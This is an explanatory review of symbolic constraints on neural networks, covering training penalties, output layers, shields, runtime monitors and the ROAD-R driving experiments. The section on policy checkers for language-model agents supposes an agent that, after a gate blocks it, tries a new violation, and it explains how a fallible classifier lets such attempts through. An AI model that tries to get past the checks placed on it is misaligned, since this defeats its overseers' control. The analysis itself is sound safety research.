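# Symbolic constraints on neural networks: the evidence on safety, controllability and interpretability

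## What a symbolic constraint is and the three claims made for it

A symbolic constraint is an explicit rule, written in logic or another formal language, that a neural network's outputs, actions or internal concepts should satisfy. A system that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules is called neurosymbolic. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, trace the idea to programs from around 1990 whose neurons and connections matched a set of hand-written rules. Today's versions range from an extra penalty in a classifier's training to software that checks a robot's next move before it is carried out.

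Advocates claim that such rules make learned systems safer, easier to control and easier to understand. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. An example of a traffic light with two lamps shows why.

### Networks, formulas and concepts

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a camera image, it produces probabilities, such as 0.8 that a red light is on. During training, a program compares these outputs with known correct answers (labels) and computes the loss, a number that is larger the worse the outputs are. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many times. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the outputs are consistent with each other, so a network can give the same photograph a high probability of showing a shark and a low probability of showing a fish.

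A logical formula can rule that out. It consists of true-or-false variables combined using "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Giunchiglia and colleagues give the examples "if it is a shark, it is a fish" and "if it is a shark, it is not a trout". A formula only sorts combinations of true and false values into allowed and forbidden ones. Some variables stand for the final answer. Others, called concepts, are named intermediate variables on which the final answer depends, such as "pedestrian".

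The traffic light example comes from *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024). A network takes an image of the light and outputs one probability that red is on and another that green is on. The rule is "not both red and green". Suppose the network gives red 0.8 and green 0.6, and treats the two as independent given the image, as most probabilistic systems of this kind do. Multiplying then gives 0.48 for both lights on, 0.32 for red only, 0.12 for green only and 0.08 for neither. The rule forbids only the first case. The other three add up to 0.52, so the network's output obeys the rule with probability 0.52.

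### A rule in the training loss

The least strict way to use the rule is to penalise the network for the 0.48 probability that its outputs break it. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. Here it is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. It would be zero if compliance were certain, and it grows without limit as the probability of compliance approaches zero. The training program multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. A rule turned into a training penalty is called a soft constraint, and it encourages compliance but does not guarantee it.

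The penalty is attractive because it needs no labels. The rule holds for every photograph of a traffic light, so any of them can be used for training. But the penalty carries no information about which light is on. With red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, a small cut in green's probability lowers the semantic loss by about 1.54 times the size of the cut, while the same cut in red's lowers it by only 1.15 times. Training on the rule alone therefore pushes green down harder, because green started lower. If the light is green, that is the wrong direction, and only labelled examples can correct it.

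van Krieken and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under the independence assumption the penalty vanishes only when the network is certain that at least one particular light is off, so it can never settle on "one of the two is on, and I cannot tell which". How much this matters is in dispute. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses the same two lights to argue the other side, and Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, treat independence as a modelling choice that a designer can drop.

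A second family of soft constraints uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with any value from 0 to 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. For "and" there are several candidates, and they disagree about the traffic light:

| Version of "and" | Formula | "Red and green" | "Not both" | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.48 | 0.52 | The push on one light fades as the other nears zero |
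| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Pushes both lights equally, and stops once they sum to 1 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.60 | 0.40 | Pushes only the lower value, here green |

The formulas are standard. *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (2025) sets them side by side, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares how they behave in training. The differences between them matter. Under the Łukasiewicz version, a network that gives both lights 0.5 satisfies the rule perfectly, although two independent lights, each on with probability 0.5, would both be on a quarter of the time. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) found that many of the operators, including some of the most popular, are highly unsuitable for training.

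Fuzzy values can also depend on how a rule is written. The product version matches the true probability here because each light appears in the rule only once. If the rule is written as "not both, and not both", which means the same thing, the value drops from 0.52 to 0.27. By contrast, Xu and colleagues proved that logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss.

The semantic loss uses the rule only during training, so the finished network runs without it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the network can still produce invalid outputs unless training reduced the loss to exactly zero, and that even then it may produce them on new images.

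### A rule in the output layer

A hard constraint stays in place and operates while the system runs, so that outputs breaking the rule cannot get out. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built one as a replacement for a network's final layer. The layer multiplies the probability of each possible output by 1 if the output satisfies the rule and by 0 if it does not, then divides by the total that remains:

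p(output) = q(output) × c(output) / Z

Here q is the network's probability for an output, c is the constraint's value for that output, 1 or 0, and Z is the sum of q × c over all outputs. For the traffic light, Z is 0.52. The probability of "both" becomes 0, and dividing the others by Z raises "red only" from 0.32 to 0.62, "green only" from 0.12 to 0.23, and "neither" from 0.08 to 0.15.

The network's most likely reading was that both lights were on, and the layer changes this to red. If the light is actually green, the corrected answer complies with the rule but is wrong, and the layer has cut the probability of green from 0.6 to 0.23. The harm here is small, since a car that reads the light as red will only wait. But if the network's original probabilities for red and green are swapped and the car is at a red light, the layer reports green with probability 0.62, a dangerous error that still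 complies fully with the rule.

The layer is also present during training, and labelled images train the network through it. This might lead the network to produce better numbers before the layer is applied, but only an experiment can determine whether it does.

The sum Z is hard to compute directly when there are many variables. Two lights give four readings, but thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compile the formula into a circuit that reuses common parts of the sum. This often works well, though Marra and colleagues note that in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

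A hard layer also enforces any mistake in its rule. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, distinguish rules that are too strict, which exclude valid answers, from rules that are too permissive, which allow invalid ones. For example, the rule "not both red and green" is too strict at a junction where a green arrow lights up beside a red lamp, if the network counts the arrow as "green". The layer gives the correct reading probability zero, and neither a better camera nor more training can change that. In a soft constraint, the same mistake only biases training, and labels can outweigh it. Experts still write the rules by hand, which is why Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could do it.

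### A rule that checks actions

Rules can also sit between a decision and its execution. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when a formal model indicates that the action could break a safety rule. For the car, the rule might be "if red is on, do not enter the junction". With the corrected reading from the example, the shield holds the car at a green light. With the numbers exchanged, it lets the car through on red, because the shield works from the reading and has no other access to the street. (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, also use the word "shield" for output layers of the kind above.)

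Language models have counterparts of both devices. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a formal rule. A policy checker tests an agent's proposed tool call, such as a refund or a file deletion, against formal rules before the call goes ahead.

*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a robotics proposal from Bosch, shows how such a check works on a robot that fastens screws. Before the robot tightens a screw, a planner looks up the torque limit for the thread size and material of the hole, here 0.6 newton-metres, and passes on only plans that stay within it. If the torque rises too steeply during tightening, the robot aborts. The facts about the hole come from the design files, but the screw's thread size comes from a vision model with a confidence of 0.70. The planner's conclusion that the screw fits the hole is therefore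 no more reliable than that reading. Wickramarachchi and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantee to the abstract model and the stated assumptions. They present a design with one worked case and report no measured failure rate.

### A layer of named concepts

The fourth place is inside the system, between perception and decision. Marconato and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which a neural network called the concept extractor turns the image into probabilities for named concepts, and a second stage derives the answer from those concepts and the rules. If the concepts are "red" and "green" and the rule is "go if and only if green is on and red is off", the probability of "go" after the correction above is 0.23, so the car stops.

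This gives people an intermediate step they can inspect. An engineer can explain why the car stopped by pointing to "red, 0.62". A passenger who can see that the light is green could in principle overwrite the two concepts, and the rule would then yield "go". A rule that exists only in the training loss allows neither kind of access, and Marra and colleagues count such access as an advantage of keeping the symbolic part explicit. They also note that the explanation is faithful to the reasoning that starts from the concepts, but does not explain how the network arrived at them.

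A concept's name also does not determine what makes the network predict it. The link between a concept and what makes the network predict it is called the concept's grounding. Training often provides labels only for the final decision, so the network can learn reasoning shortcuts, in which it reaches correct answers that follow the rules but uses wrongly grounded concepts.

### Who makes the claims, and how to test them

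The broadest recent statement of these claims is the RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning), which Chiatti and colleagues, seventeen researchers from universities and industry, published in August 2026 after a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. "Assurances" covers safety, with requirements such as "the system must never enter an unsafe state". "Interfacing" covers both controllability and interpretability, since it means a channel for users to guide the system and another for the system to give users explanations. Chiatti and colleagues concede that their treatment is only qualitative and that the principles still lack formal definitions and metrics. This is a real gap, because almost any result could be made to fit terms this broad.

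More authors make the claim about safety than either of the other two. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argued that stating and satisfying requirements would make learned models better suited to critical uses. Marra and colleagues, writing in November 2026 after a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, make a more exact claim. They distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, and claim guarantees only for enforcement and only relative to a formal specification, the full set of rules against which a system is checked.

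Compliance means only that the written rules are satisfied, while safety means fewer harmful outcomes. Testing for safety requires comparing the same system with and without its constraint and counting crashes, injuries or leaked records. Counting rule violations is not enough, because a working hard constraint produces zero violations by construction, even when a red light is wrongly reported to it as green. The comparison also needs a measure of useful work, since a car that never drives would pass a test that only counted harms.

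Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) make the claim about control most explicitly in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*. They propose that people query a trained network in formal logic, which would serve as a "lingua franca" between human and machine, and then steer the network by adding rules and training it further. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) contrasts this kind of alignment, through shared knowledge, with the current practice of alignment through reinforcement learning.

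*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* gives the example of an image classifier that labelled a quagga, an extinct zebra relative with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. The classifier had not been trained on quaggas. Using 150 images for each concept, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained small detectors to identify concepts such as "horse-like" and "striped" from the network's internal activity. They then added a rule that anything horse-like and striped but not black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of further training raised the rule's degree of truth from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga's zebra score fell to 0.08, while the network still recognised it as horse-like and striped.

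That result clearly shows that adding a rule can change behaviour in the intended direction. But it covers only one rule and one image, and there is no figure for how the retraining affected the classifier's other categories. As a testable claim, controllability means that changing a rule changes behaviour as intended and that the drawbacks are acceptable.

Suppose an engineer changes the traffic light constraint from "not both" to "exactly one light is on". In a hard layer, the change takes effect at once, without retraining. The probability of "neither" drops to zero, "red only" rises to 0.73 and "green only" rises to 0.27. But the system can then no longer output "neither" when a power cut turns both lights off. With a soft constraint, the engineer would have to retrain the network and then measure whether anything had changed.

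Advocates base the claim of interpretability on the system's structure. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, use a distinction between explainability, the capacity to justify an output, and interpretability, how easily a human can understand a model's behaviour. They expect symbols to provide interpretability. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols have the same meaning in the network as in the rules. Marconato and colleagues also treat interpretability as dependent on correct grounding.

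Interpretability here means that people can correctly tell why an output arose, or can predict and correct the system. A readable structure is not enough to show this, because an engineer could read "red, 0.62" and wrongly conclude that the red lamp was on. Testing for interpretability requires showing the concepts and rules to one group of participants but not to another, and scoring how often each group is right.

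Some of the claims can also hold for a system when others do not. Chiatti and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes machine-checked mathematical proofs, is easy to instruct, because a user can give it new lemmas, but cannot explain why it proposes a lemma of its own. Its proofs are still certain to be correct.

The scope objection applies to all three claims. A constraint guarantees nothing outside its encoded scope, meaning the properties, variables and assumptions in its specification. A system can therefore obey every rule it has and still cause a harm that no rule covers, or defeat the purpose of a rule because a symbol in it does not mean what its name suggests. Marra and colleagues accept the main point of this objection, that a model can provably meet its specification without doing what the user intended.

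## What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

The guarantees that advocates claim for hard constraints rest on mathematical proofs. A proof covers every input, which no experiment can do. But it holds only under the theorem's assumptions, and some of those are harder to satisfy in practice than the rule itself.

### Output layers for linear rules

The traffic light layer worked on true-or-false outputs. Many networks output quantities instead, such as a speed and a steering angle, and their rules are often linear inequalities. Control engineers already had a correction for a single rule of this kind, which Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended to several. For one rule of the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs, the corrected output is

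y′ = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

The max term is the amount by which the output breaks the rule. If the output obeys the rule, the term is zero and the output passes through unchanged. Both a and b can vary with the input, as a speed limit varies with the road.

If a network has two outputs and the first must be at least as large as the second, then a is (−1, 1) and b is 0. An output of (3, 5) breaks this rule by 2. The sum of the squares of a's entries, ‖a‖², is also 2, so the formula moves the output to (4, 4), the nearest point that obeys the rule.

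If the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then moving an output to the nearest permitted point never increases its distance from an answer that obeys the rule. For example, if the right answer was (4.5, 4), the network's output was 1.8 away from it and the corrected output is 0.5 away. This guarantee doesn't hold for true-or-false outputs. In the traffic light example, if the light is green, changing "both on" to "red only" turns one mistake into two.

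With several rules at once, the nearest permitted point has no simple formula in general. Min and Azizan's layer therefore moves the value of each broken rule exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the other rules alone. They proved that the result satisfies every rule on every input, given two assumptions. Some output must satisfy all the rules together, and the rules must be linearly independent, so there can be no more rules than outputs. (A rule with both a lower and an upper limit counts once.)

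Compliance alone is a weak result, because a layer that always produced the same harmless output would also comply. A classical theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. Min and Azizan proved that networks with their layer can do the same for any continuous function that obeys the rules. Their proof starts with an ordinary network that is close to the target function. The layer leaves the target unchanged, because the target already obeys the rules, and it can enlarge the gap between network and target only by a bounded factor. Bringing the ordinary network closer to the target therefore also brings the corrected network closer.

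This theorem is about what some network can represent, and training may not find that network.

Min and Azizan also ran a small test of whether training with the layer improves accuracy. They trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with the layer, 1.85 for a network with no constraint, and 2.36 with a soft constraint. The rules in this test were true of the curve and covered the range outside the training data, which is the most favourable case for a hard layer.

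The same layer can keep a robot away from an obstacle by using a control barrier function. In the simplest case, this function is the distance to the obstacle, and the robot may approach no faster than a fixed multiple of that distance. If the multiple is 1 per second, a robot 3 metres away may approach at up to 3 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second, so it never reaches the obstacle. When the robot's equations of motion have the right form, this rule is a linear constraint on its commands at each moment.

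Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with two obstacles and scored each run on distance from the target and control effort, with lower scores being better. The robot with the layer never broke the limit and scored 519. An unconstrained network scored 422 but broke the limit badly, while a conventional safety filter stayed within the limit but scored 948. The guarantee requires correct equations of motion, which were known here because the robot was simulated.

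In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the independence assumption fails. Their simulated robot had two commands, three obstacles and further limits on position and speed, so it had more rules than outputs. With Min and Azizan's layer, the robot hit two of the obstacles, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Zhao and colleagues' layer requires only that the rules vary continuously with the input and that some permitted output always exists. It goes through combinations of rules and, for each one, computes a point where those rules are exactly at their limits. It then discards every point that breaks another rule and picks the closest of the rest. Zhao and colleagues proved compliance and universal approximation for the layer. Their robot avoided all three obstacles.

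The drawback is computing time, because the number of combinations can reach 2^m − 1 for m rules, which is over a million for twenty rules. In a test with only five outputs, the new layer took 1.3 seconds on 1,000 cases. Min and Azizan's layer took 0.002 seconds, though it broke almost all the equality rules by small amounts. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer to a network that had trained without it, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle and never reached its goal.

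### Nonlinear rules, up to a tolerance

Many physical rules are nonlinear, such as staying outside a round obstacle. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle these with a layer that replaces each rule with a linear approximation at the current output, takes a limited step towards satisfying it, and repeats this from the new point. They proved that the squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so enough steps bring it below any chosen tolerance.

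The violation may not reach zero in a finite number of steps. In a robot planning problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints, Goertzen and colleagues ran 500 steps from each of 100 starting positions. The largest remaining violation of the equations of motion was 0.058. For the obstacle rule, it was 0.006, on a scale where the obstacle's edge has the value 1. A designer can compensate for a known obstacle error of this size by drawing the obstacle slightly larger.

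The proof holds only if the violation has a nonzero slope wherever the output breaks the rules, because the correction follows that slope. Taken alone, the obstacle rule in the test fails this requirement at the exact centre of the elliptical obstacle. The slope there is zero, so the correction is also zero, and a planned position at that point would stay inside the obstacle however many steps the layer took. A network will rarely output that exact point, but close to it the slope is small and the correction starts slowly.

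### How a shield is computed

A shield has to look ahead because an action that is legal now can make a later violation unavoidable. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking. If the light turns red when the car is 10 metres from the line, the car cannot stop in time to comply with a rule against entering on red.

The usual model for looking ahead is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's method of choosing actions.

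Engineers often write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The formula "G not (red and enter)" means the car never enters the junction on red. This is a safety rule in the technical sense, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing afterwards can repair it. "F arrive" is not a safety rule, because a car that has not yet arrived may still arrive later.

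Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield roughly as follows:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and enters a "violated" state as soon as something breaks the rule.
2. Combine the automaton with the decision process, so that each combined state records both the agent's situation and the status of the rule.
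3. For each combined state, compute the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy could achieve from there. Violated states get the value 1. For every other state, average the values of the next states for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the lowest average. Repeat until the values settle.
4. Set a risk budget, such as 5%, and check that the value of the starting state does not exceed it. If it does, no shield is possible.
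5. While the system runs, have the agent propose an action together with a risk budget for each possible next state. Accept the proposal only if the average of these budgets is within the current budget and no state gets less than its value from step 3.

In most applications nobody knows the probabilities exactly. A robust shield works with an interval for each probability and assumes the worst values in those intervals in steps 3 and 5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that this shield is sound, meaning that whatever the agent proposes, the probability of a violation stays within the budget for every set of probabilities the intervals allow. If the intervals come from samples and contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds with the same confidence.

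They also proved that the shield is close to optimal, meaning that for every safe policy, the shield accepts one that earns almost the same reward. If the values in step 3 are exact, the rewards are equal. This second theorem requires the starting value in step 4 to be strictly below the budget. Shields often work on a simplified set of states, and the simplification must not merge two different histories that could actually occur.

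The budgets in step 5 solve a problem that shields cannot avoid if they have access only to what has happened so far, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2, each room contains a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the tolerated risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would choose it in both exceeds the limit, because disaster is certain. A shield that observes the agent in room 1 cannot tell what it would have done in room 2, so the shield must either block a safe agent or let the unsafe one through.

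If the agent has to assign its risk budget before the toss, say 100% to room 1 and nothing to room 2, the shield has the information it was missing. The problem also disappears when the tolerated risk is zero, since classical shields are then both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues note that a popular shortcut, blocking an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, does not guarantee a limit on total risk, because two actions can each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

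### Twenty uses of a risky action

Suppose a plan uses a risky action 20 times, the limit on total risk is 5%, and the model's estimate is 0.1% per use. The estimated probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so the shield allows the plan. If the true risk is 2% per use, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is more than six times the limit even though the shield's arithmetic is correct.

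A robust shield whose interval runs from 0 to 2% blocks this plan because it uses 2% in every calculation. The remaining budget is 3.1% after one successful use and 1.1% after two, which is less than the 2% needed for a third. The agent is allowed to use the action only twice instead of 20 times, which could make the plan useless even if the true risk was 0.1%.

More data narrows the interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula. With a 5% chance of error, its upper end falls just below 2% after 183 trials without a failure. The shield would accept all 20 uses only once the upper end was about 0.256%, which takes 1,439 trials without a failure. These figures are for a single unknown probability. If the model has 100 of them and the chance of error for the whole model is to stay at 5%, each interval can have only a 0.05% chance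 of error, and this action alone needs 3,234 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to come from the environment in which the agent will act. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew their samples from a simulator, which is reasonable for testing a theorem, but such intervals do not account for differences between the simulator and the real environment.

### What a monitor can enforce

Policy checkers for language-model agents usually work only from the actions as they arrive, with no model of what happens next. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors of this kind, which watch another program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety rules.

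One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send a message.

Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule "nobody can work out the secret from the program's messages". Whether the rule holds depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. The monitor also cannot enforce "every user eventually gets access", because there is no moment at which this rule has definitely been broken. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety rule, but a monitor that detects the deadline approaching still cannot keep it from passing.

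Developers can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. The file rule prevents leaks this way, but it also blocks every harmless message after a file has been read. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything would satisfy any safety rule.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker ruled out such easy successes by requiring a monitor to be sound, so that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves the behaviour of programs that already obey. They proved that a monitor able to hold back actions and insert others can enforce some rules that are not safety rules.

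Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asked how much of this carries over to agents that send emails and move money, where many actions are irreversible. One example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A monitor that can hold back a payment can wait for the confirmation before releasing it, but a gate that must decide on each tool call at once cannot. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt an agent that was about to confirm. Ray proved that such a gate can soundly and transparently enforce exactly those safety rules whose violations it can detect with its memory, provided that every yes-or-no fact it consults is correct.

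That proviso matters a lot for language-model agents. Enforcing a daily spending cap for each recipient requires only addition and a reliable clock, and enforcing "send nothing after the user withdraws access" requires only a record of whether the user has withdrawn it. But enforcing "never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires deciding whether a text contains personal data, which in practice is done by a fallible classifier. If the classifier has a 5% chance of missing each violation, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets past the gate. Even the rules that can be checked exactly are narrow in scope, so an agent can comply with a per-recipient cap while paying the maximum to each of ten recipients.

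Ray also proved that records of an agent running without a gate are not enough, in general, to predict how it will behave with one. Two agents can act identically until the gate first blocks an action, after which one gives up and the other attempts a new violation. Developers therefore have to test the agent with the gate in place.

### The computational price

Checking a finished output against a rule usually takes little computation, but finding an output that obeys the rule can take far more. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with Sudoku. The number of steps needed to check a completed grid grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the number needed to find a solution may grow exponentially.

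The same gap affects layers that repair outputs. Suppose a network's yes-or-no outputs break a logical formula, and a layer has to find the permitted output that changes the fewest of them. Deciding whether some permitted output changes at most k values is NP-complete. Checking a proposed correction is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe no such method exists. The problem is this hard because, when k equals the number of outputs, it becomes the question of whether any output satisfies the formula, which is the original NP-complete problem.

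Computing the exact probability that a formula holds is harder still. This task is called weighted model counting, and the traffic light layer performed it when it computed Z. If every variable has probability 0.5, Z is the number of permitted outputs divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. A method that computes Z exactly for any formula could therefore also count that formula's solutions. This makes the task #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that are easy to check.

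These are worst-case results, and the circuits that Ahmed and colleagues use avoid the worst case for many formulas. Linear rules on continuous outputs are also much easier, since standard solvers find the nearest permitted point in polynomial time. But when the exact computation is impractical, the designer has to approximate it, and the guarantee then covers only what the approximation preserves.

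Rules can be hard to analyse even before anyone enforces them. A developer may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this in every case if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm can always answer it if the counters only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed limit, and the rules meet a few other restrictions. Spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions all meet these conditions.

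### The scope objection, stated exactly

The theorems about layers, shields and monitors all prove compliance on certain assumptions. To get from there to safety, four conditions have to hold:

- The specification covers the harm. The theorems take the specification as given.
- The perception is right. Kong and colleagues describe a Sudoku system in which a network reads the digits and a symbolic solver fills in the grid. The solution always satisfies the rules for the digits as the network read them, so a misread digit can lead to a perfect solution of the wrong puzzle.
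- The environment model is right, or at least its intervals contain the truth. This is the condition that failed in the example with 20 uses.
- The rules are feasible, so that a permitted action exists whenever the system needs one. For the car that is already too close to the line, none does. In some of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests with little data, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

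According to the scope objection, the guarantee lapses if any one of these conditions fails. Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about their own layer, writing that its guarantees "do not by themselves ensure that the constraints are complete". They also warn that the model of the system may be inaccurate and that real use may differ from testing. Overreliance on the method, they add, could lead to unsafe behaviour if someone omits a hazard or models it wrongly. They recommend independent validation, monitoring and a safety analysis specific to the application.

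### How far the reply succeeds

The objection is logically correct. The best reply is that an unconstrained network also depends on assumptions, which nobody has written down. Engineers can test explicit assumptions, monitor them while the system runs, and widen them where they are in doubt.

This reply is strong for the environment model. The calculation above gives the number of trials that would justify 20 uses and the number of uses that are acceptable without those trials. There is no comparable calculation for an unconstrained network. Monitoring is less reassuring, because at a true risk of 2% per use the first failure comes after 50 uses on average, and by then the harm has happened. It works better when there are near misses or other early signs to count.

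Feasibility is often testable as well. For a finite model, step 4 of the shield's construction determines before deployment whether any policy stays within the budget.

A guarantee can partly cover perception errors. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) note that most guarantees for controllers of this type assume access to the system's true state. They train a component that estimates the state from measurements, along with a bound on how far measurement errors can throw the estimate off. A controller that tolerates errors of that size keeps its guarantee. For example, if a robot's position estimate is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres, its designer can add a 20-centimetre margin around every obstacle. Their proof of the bound relies on a learned model of the system, so the bound holds for the real system only if that model is accurate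 enough.

A margin of this kind does not help when a network classifies a red light as green. The designer can add such misclassifications to the model as events with a probability, but must then estimate that probability from trials and give it an interval, as with any other probability in the model.

The reply is weakest for the specification. Even within the model, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note, no number of samples can prove that an unobserved event is impossible. They therefore assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, so that enough trials would probably have revealed it. The guarantee doesn't cover rarer events. A hazard that has no state in the model is a bigger problem, because there is no interval to widen and nothing to sample.

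Ray proposes that developers report the language of their rules, the facts the gate uses, its error rates, whether the agent can detect that the gate has blocked it, and the data behind any statistical guarantee. Such a report would help outsiders determine what the rules cover, but it would not extend that coverage.

The reply therefore shows that conditional guarantees are useful, but not that they guarantee safety in general. How useful they are depends on the setting. For a robot that tightens screws in a fixed workplace, engineers can list the main hazards and measure most of the relevant probabilities, so a proof can cover much of the danger. On a public road, no list of hazards is complete, and a proof covers only the hazards that someone has written down.

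## Experiments that compare constrained and unconstrained perception networks

In the best-known experiment on constrained perception, which also concerns driving, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (*ROAD-R*, 2022) wrote 243 logical rules for a set of street videos and compared six video-recognition networks with and without them. Experiments like this can show whether following the rules raises or lowers accuracy, and whether a network trained with rules makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. They aren't needed to show that corrected outputs follow the rules, because a proof can guarantee that.

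### The rules and how they were chosen

The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car. The ROAD-R website lists 15 for training, 3 for validation and 4 for testing. Human annotators drew a box around each road user and traffic light in each frame and gave it labels from a list of 41, made up of 10 agents (such as "pedestrian"), 19 actions (such as "moving towards") and 12 locations (such as "left pavement"). A network trained on these videos draws its own boxes and gives every label a score between 0 and 1. Labels that score above a chosen threshold count as predicted.

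Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together. For example, a light cannot be both red and green. Others limit which agents can perform an action, such as "if an agent is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Two rules require labels to be present: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. The 41 labels have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, of which the rules allow just under 5 million.

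Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first list of rules by hand, removed rules that followed from the others, and kept only those that every human-labelled box in the dataset satisfied. The last step removed at least one obviously true rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time. Some annotators had given a box both labels by mistake, and the researchers dropped the rule to keep the rules and the data consistent. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, they later mentioned another true rule that the labels break, that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing. They called it odd to train a network on labels known to be wrong and then correct the network when it reproduces them.

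The same step can also keep a rule that is false in real traffic, if the annotators never contradicted it. Under one of the 243 rules, a light cannot be red and amber at once, and PiShield's *Autonomous driving* page uses this combination as its example of a prediction that needs correcting. But the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green, so a network that reads such a light correctly breaks the rule. Under another rule, a cyclist cannot brake, which makes sense only because the label "brake" refers partly to lit brake lights.

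The rules describe which combinations of labels can exist, not how people should drive or walk. Giunchiglia and colleagues deliberately left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. Breaking a rule is therefore a sign that the network has misread the scene, not in itself a dangerous act.

### How often the networks broke the rules

The six networks were among the best available at the time, and they had learned only from the labelled videos. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* shows one of them labelling a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

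The problem is probably less serious than these percentages suggest. A box with no label above the threshold breaks two rules, because it has neither an agent nor a location. The average prediction also broke roughly two rules, so many of the violations probably come from boxes that the network left blank or half labelled. The rise at high thresholds fits this explanation, because raising the threshold only removes labels, which can't create a contradiction such as "red and green".

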